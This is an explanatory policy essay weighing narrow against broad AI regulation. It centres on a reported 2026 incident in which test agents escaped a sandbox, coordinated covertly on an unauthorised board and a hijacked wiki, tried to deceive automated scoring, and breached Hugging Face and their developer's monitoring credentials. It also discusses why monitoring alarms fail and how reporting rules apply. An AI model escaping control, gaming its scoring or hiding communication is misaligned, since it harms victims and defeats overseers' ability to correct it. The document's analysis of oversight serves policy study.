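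City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, warned that Europeans might not get Apple's new AI features because of the EU's AI Act and Digital Markets Act. This is weak evidence against AI regulation, because Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and brought the features to European iPhones in 2025.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. The total is roughly 5–9% of the system's price. The Commission was promoting the law, and legislators later changed the text, so the real cost could be quite different. Nobody can measure it yet because most of the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

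These costs come from regulating ordinary uses of AI. Adding another danger to the tests for frontier models would take a handful of very large developers some time and money, but would not directly cost a company that makes hiring software anything. Narrow rules can also be expensive if they overlap. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, asked in January 2025 for a common baseline of cybersecurity and incident-reporting rules, because companies face duplicate and contradictory ones.

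#### Can existing law handle the rest?

*Shaping the AI Revolution* (Mittelsteadt 2024), a brief for the Mercatus Center, argues that governments should regulate conduct rather than AI models. Fraud and theft have been crimes for centuries, whatever the tools used, while a rule about today's models will soon be out of date. The brief cites the Federal Communications Commission, which confirmed that an existing law on automated phone calls applies to AI-generated voices. By autumn 2024, the Food and Drug Administration had also approved more than 900 medical devices that use AI.

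His brief also has evidence of a weakness in this approach. In 2020 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify their powers over AI, and only 12% complied. Mittelsteadt blames this on the order coming just before a change of president, and wants the government to try again and publish a map of who regulates what. Until it does, the claim that existing law covers most other harms is partly a guess. He also warns against giving any one risk too much weight without ample evidence, which is awkward for supporters of a short list that includes biological weapons.

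### What does a short list leave out?

The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) warns that slow regulation could lead to systematic discrimination against disadvantaged groups, among other harms. It accepts that existing regulators can oversee a single-purpose program, such as one for financial prediction. But if schools, hospitals and banks all use the same general-purpose model, it is hard to tell which law or agency covers the model itself.

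One reply is that a bank remains responsible for its lending decisions, whichever model it uses. This reply is weaker when there is no regulated organisation between the model and the person it harms, such as when a child talks directly to a general-purpose chatbot rather than through a school or clinic.

The Future of Life Institute wants developers of the most advanced models to prove that a model is safe and beneficial before they get a licence to release it, which goes much further than most current laws. Mittelsteadt thinks that certifying a model as free of risk is impossible, because laboratory tests can't reveal everything that will happen in use. His objection rules out requiring zero risk, but a licence could set a lower standard.

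The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* lists fake media that distort public information alongside cyberattacks and weapons as dangers. It argues that AI risks come from the way models, institutions and infrastructure interact, so officials can't assess them one technology at a time. This matters even for cyberattacks, since a benchmark that measures how well a model breaks software may not measure how well it deceives employees. But a general rule against manipulation would require officials to decide which attempts to persuade people are illegitimate, and they could use that power against their critics.

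Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI laws on work and civil rights. It cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Even the Manhattan Institute wants the government to monitor AI's effect on jobs. But testing a frontier model reveals little about unemployment, and the usual remedies, such as training and benefits, don't depend on AI law.

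Many of these harms are easier to measure than the risk of an epidemic. If lending software wrongly rejects 1% of two million applicants a year (invented numbers), it harms 20,000 people annually, and a regulator can find this by checking the records. But the bank can reconsider those applications and pay compensation, while nobody can undo an epidemic. Good evidence of harm is therefore a reason to enforce rules on lending now, but it doesn't make lending a better use of a biosecurity specialist's time.

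#### Models inside companies and the role of security agencies

Leicht and Phillips-Robins make two objections that apply even if cyberattacks and biological weapons are the right dangers to worry about. One is that a review before release may miss some of the most serious risks, which could come from models that companies use internally. California's law helps a little by requiring large developers to send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. These assessments can describe a company's precautions, but they will probably arrive too late to stop an agent that is already misbehaving.

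They also object that if civilian agencies can't assess AI, the government will turn to intelligence agencies and the military, which tend towards secrecy and central control and have little experience of regulating domestic companies. Those agencies might, for example, persuade a president to ban open-weight models because nobody had prepared a better way to judge them.

This is an objection to giving security agencies control. A government could focus on a short list of dangers and still put a civilian agency in charge, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins themselves want reviews to start with CAISI. But the choice of dangers affects the choice of agency. A government that cares mainly about hacking and weapons will find most of its experts in places like the NSA, so it has to build up civilian expertise if it wants an alternative.

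### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these arguments because it had no human attacker. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

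The agents got out, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, learned from the agents' records. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Early accounts had described the agents as looking for the answers to their test, but they could already produce answers.

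The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. Around the end of May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it told the public on 16 July, it had already reported the attack to law enforcement but still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as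 a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were to blame, and it announced this the following day.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Which rules would have caught it?

#### A cyber test before release

OpenAI would have learned little from a classified benchmark like the NSA's, since it was already testing the same kind of skill. The early-access period in Executive Order 14409 also depends on a planned release, but the model that led the attack was a prototype for internal research only.

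The administration did consider the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and approved its broad launch on 8 July, the day the main part of the attack began by OpenAI's account. Officials may have judged correctly that customers could use the model safely, but that judgement did not depend on how OpenAI's own agents were behaving in a test. The government's assessment system was still unfinished, as the NSA's benchmark was not due until August. But a better benchmark would also have missed the agents' behaviour, because it measures what a model can do when testers ask it to.

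#### A duty to prevent loss of control

California's law covers loss of control but requires a report only in limited circumstances. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. The law also covers some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models, but only when it happens outside evaluations, according to Mission Local. State officials therefore concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

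The EU's AI Act may have a similar gap. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that its incident-reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. He thinks the duty probably doesn't cover the attack. His argument is strong for the prototype but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing at about the time of the attack.

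A more useful duty would apply while developers are training and testing a model. They would have to monitor whether agents stay within their limits, and stop the test if they don't. OpenAI would have had to stop the test in late May, when its staff saw agents on the internet without permission, or at the latest on 27 June. In August, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to extend its law to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

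State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and he was running for Congress when he said this. Even if he is right, SB 1047 addressed mass deaths and damage to critical infrastructure, so it was narrower than European regulation. It differed from the later law mainly in being stricter, and would have required audits and a way to shut models down.

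#### Incident reporting

A reporting rule could have warned officials before the attack, depending on when its deadline began to run. This table compares four deadlines, assuming that each rule covers incidents during testing that hurt nobody. The state laws don't cover such incidents.

| Deadline | Report due if the 27 June alert starts the clock | Report due if the 20 July discovery starts it |
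|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (House Democrats' request to five developers) | 29 June | 22 July |
| 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | 30 June | 23 July |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill) | 4 July | 27 July |
| 15 days (California) | 12 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines run from the alert, officials get a report four to nine days before the main part of the attack under the three shorter deadlines, and in the middle of it under California's. If the deadlines run from when OpenAI discovers that it is responsible, every report is due after OpenAI's public announcement.

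What triggers a report therefore matters more here than whether the deadline is two days or seven. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June probably would not have thought they had a serious incident to report. A rule that names an observable event, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, leaves less to their judgement. Someone in government would still have had to read the report and phone OpenAI during a national holiday week.

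A member of Congress introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, two days before the alert, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов'язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), the bill would impose fines of up to $2 million for violations and cover models that try to evade controls, gain unauthorised access or resist shutdown. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well.

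Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. So the bill as introduced would probably not cover the attack that came just before it.

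### Does loss of control belong on the list?

A defender of the narrow approach could reply that the attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack, so a focus on cyber risk already covers it. This is partly true, because better security at Hugging Face would have helped whether the attacker was a criminal or software.

Other measures against hacking depend on there being a human attacker. Developers use account checks and filters to stop malicious customers, but OpenAI was running these agents itself and had removed the filters on purpose. Prosecutors usually have to show that a person intended to break in, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that had done the same thing would probably have faced an indictment or sanctions.

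Existing law can still help in such a case. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. Victims may eventually find it easier to sue under the CLAIM Act, a draft bill that, according to The Legal 500, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. The threat of lawsuits might have made OpenAI more careful in June, but it would not have given Hugging Face advance warning of the attack.

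Sceptics can also point to the limited damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading developers had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the agents in July were only trying to do well in a test, and the same monitoring failures could have let them into a hospital's network. As with software flaws, it makes sense to fix a weakness before it causes the worst harm it could.

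The case for adding loss of control as a third danger, alongside cyber and biological risk, is therefore strong. The attack also supports rules that apply before a developer plans a release. It is not evidence for broad regulation, because rules on hiring or lending would have done nothing to prevent it.

### Governing whatever officials happen to notice

Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry about "governance by streetlight", a reference to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Officials deal with the dangers they know about, so developers can avoid regulation by hiding others. A company that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model might therefore hesitate to tell the government, which would leave officials less time to prepare defences.

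Much of what officials learned in 2026 reached them by chance. The Fable suspension followed another company's report of a jailbreak, and Hugging Face happened to catch its intruders. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission, but it is unclear which of the EU's reporting deadlines applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm.

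Broad regulation doesn't solve this problem, because a law that covers every kind of harm can still depend on companies to discover what their models are doing. It can even make careful companies look worse. Suppose that Alder's agents break out of their tests ten times a year and Alder notices eight of these incidents, while a rival notices only four of its 40 (these numbers are invented). Alder reports twice as many incidents although its agents break out a quarter as often. Officials who judge developers by the number of reports will investigate the wrong company and give Alder a reason to look less carefully.

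Good monitoring is also difficult. Küsters notes that a suspicious pattern is easy to recognise in one agent's records afterwards but hard to use as an alarm across millions of agents. Suppose Alder runs a million agents and ten of them break out. A monitor that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are real. This makes it easier to understand why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, and suggests that regulators should check how a company handles alarms as well as whether it has them.

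Independent investigators could reveal some of what reports leave out, if they had enough freedom. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records and interview staff. Küsters suggests aviation as a precedent, because independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as flights by certified aircraft. An equivalent for AI would cover models that nobody outside the company has used.

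### Middle courses

#### A narrow core with broader monitoring

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that combines a short list of dangers with wider duties to test and report. According to Baker Botts, the proposal covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

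The government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause harm roughly as large as what the state laws call catastrophic (over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries). The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend the model, and it would need an order from a federal judge.

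Under such a law, Commerce could not have suspended Fable 5 in June with a private letter. That is good protection against arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in it. The bill might have helped less in July, because an official who learned of the alert on 27 June would have struggled to prove a risk of $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override some state laws on reporting and outside evaluation, so whether it strengthens oversight depends partly on how it defines a major incident.

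In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate before they decide what to regulate. They propose reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They say these measures would burden companies very little and mostly cost taxpayers money. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but optimistic for incident reporting, because someone has to investigate false alarms.

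This approach is a good answer to the streetlight problem because officials can collect information about many dangers without writing rules for each. But information alone doesn't stop an attack. If officials had learned on 30 June that OpenAI's agents were breaking out, they would have needed the power to halt the test, and passing a new law takes longer than eight days. Preparing to regulate must therefore include some emergency powers from the start.

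#### A list that changes with the evidence

The Federation of American Scientists recommends a small set of early-warning indicators, such as how long models can work without help and how much AI research they can do. Officials would tie each indicator to a decision in advance. For example, they might agree to add loss of control to the list when agents first break out of a developer's test environment without being instructed to. In 2026, that agreement would have led to new duties well before the attack, if OpenAI had reported what its staff saw in May.

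Officials need different kinds of evidence for different risks. Cyberattacks leave records, so officials can add a kind of attack to their list, or drop one, as reports accumulate. If a government waited for similar records of biological attacks, it would add biology to its list after an epidemic had started. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether evidence that would change someone's mind is likely to arrive before it is too late to act. For biological attacks it may well not, so officials would have to rely on forecasts and laboratory trials. Evidence of discrimination usually does arrive in time, which is one reason to leave discrimination to regulators who can investigate complaints and correct decisions afterwards.

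Officials will find it easier to add dangers to a list for testing than to remove them, because they are more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for an unnecessary test. One remedy is to let each entry expire after about three years unless the responsible agency publishes evidence for keeping it. Officials would then also have to debate regularly the dangers they added during a crisis and stopped thinking about.

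#### What could Congress pass?

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The Legal 500 reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Her plan would give the existing tests much more force without necessarily adding rules for ordinary uses of AI.

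The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there, so at least four Republicans would have to agree, and Trump could still veto the result. Rules for frontier models have a better chance than most because they have supporters in both parties. The main dispute may be over state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reported that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, which would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Under that version, Congress could start with a short list of dangers and leave states free to add to it.
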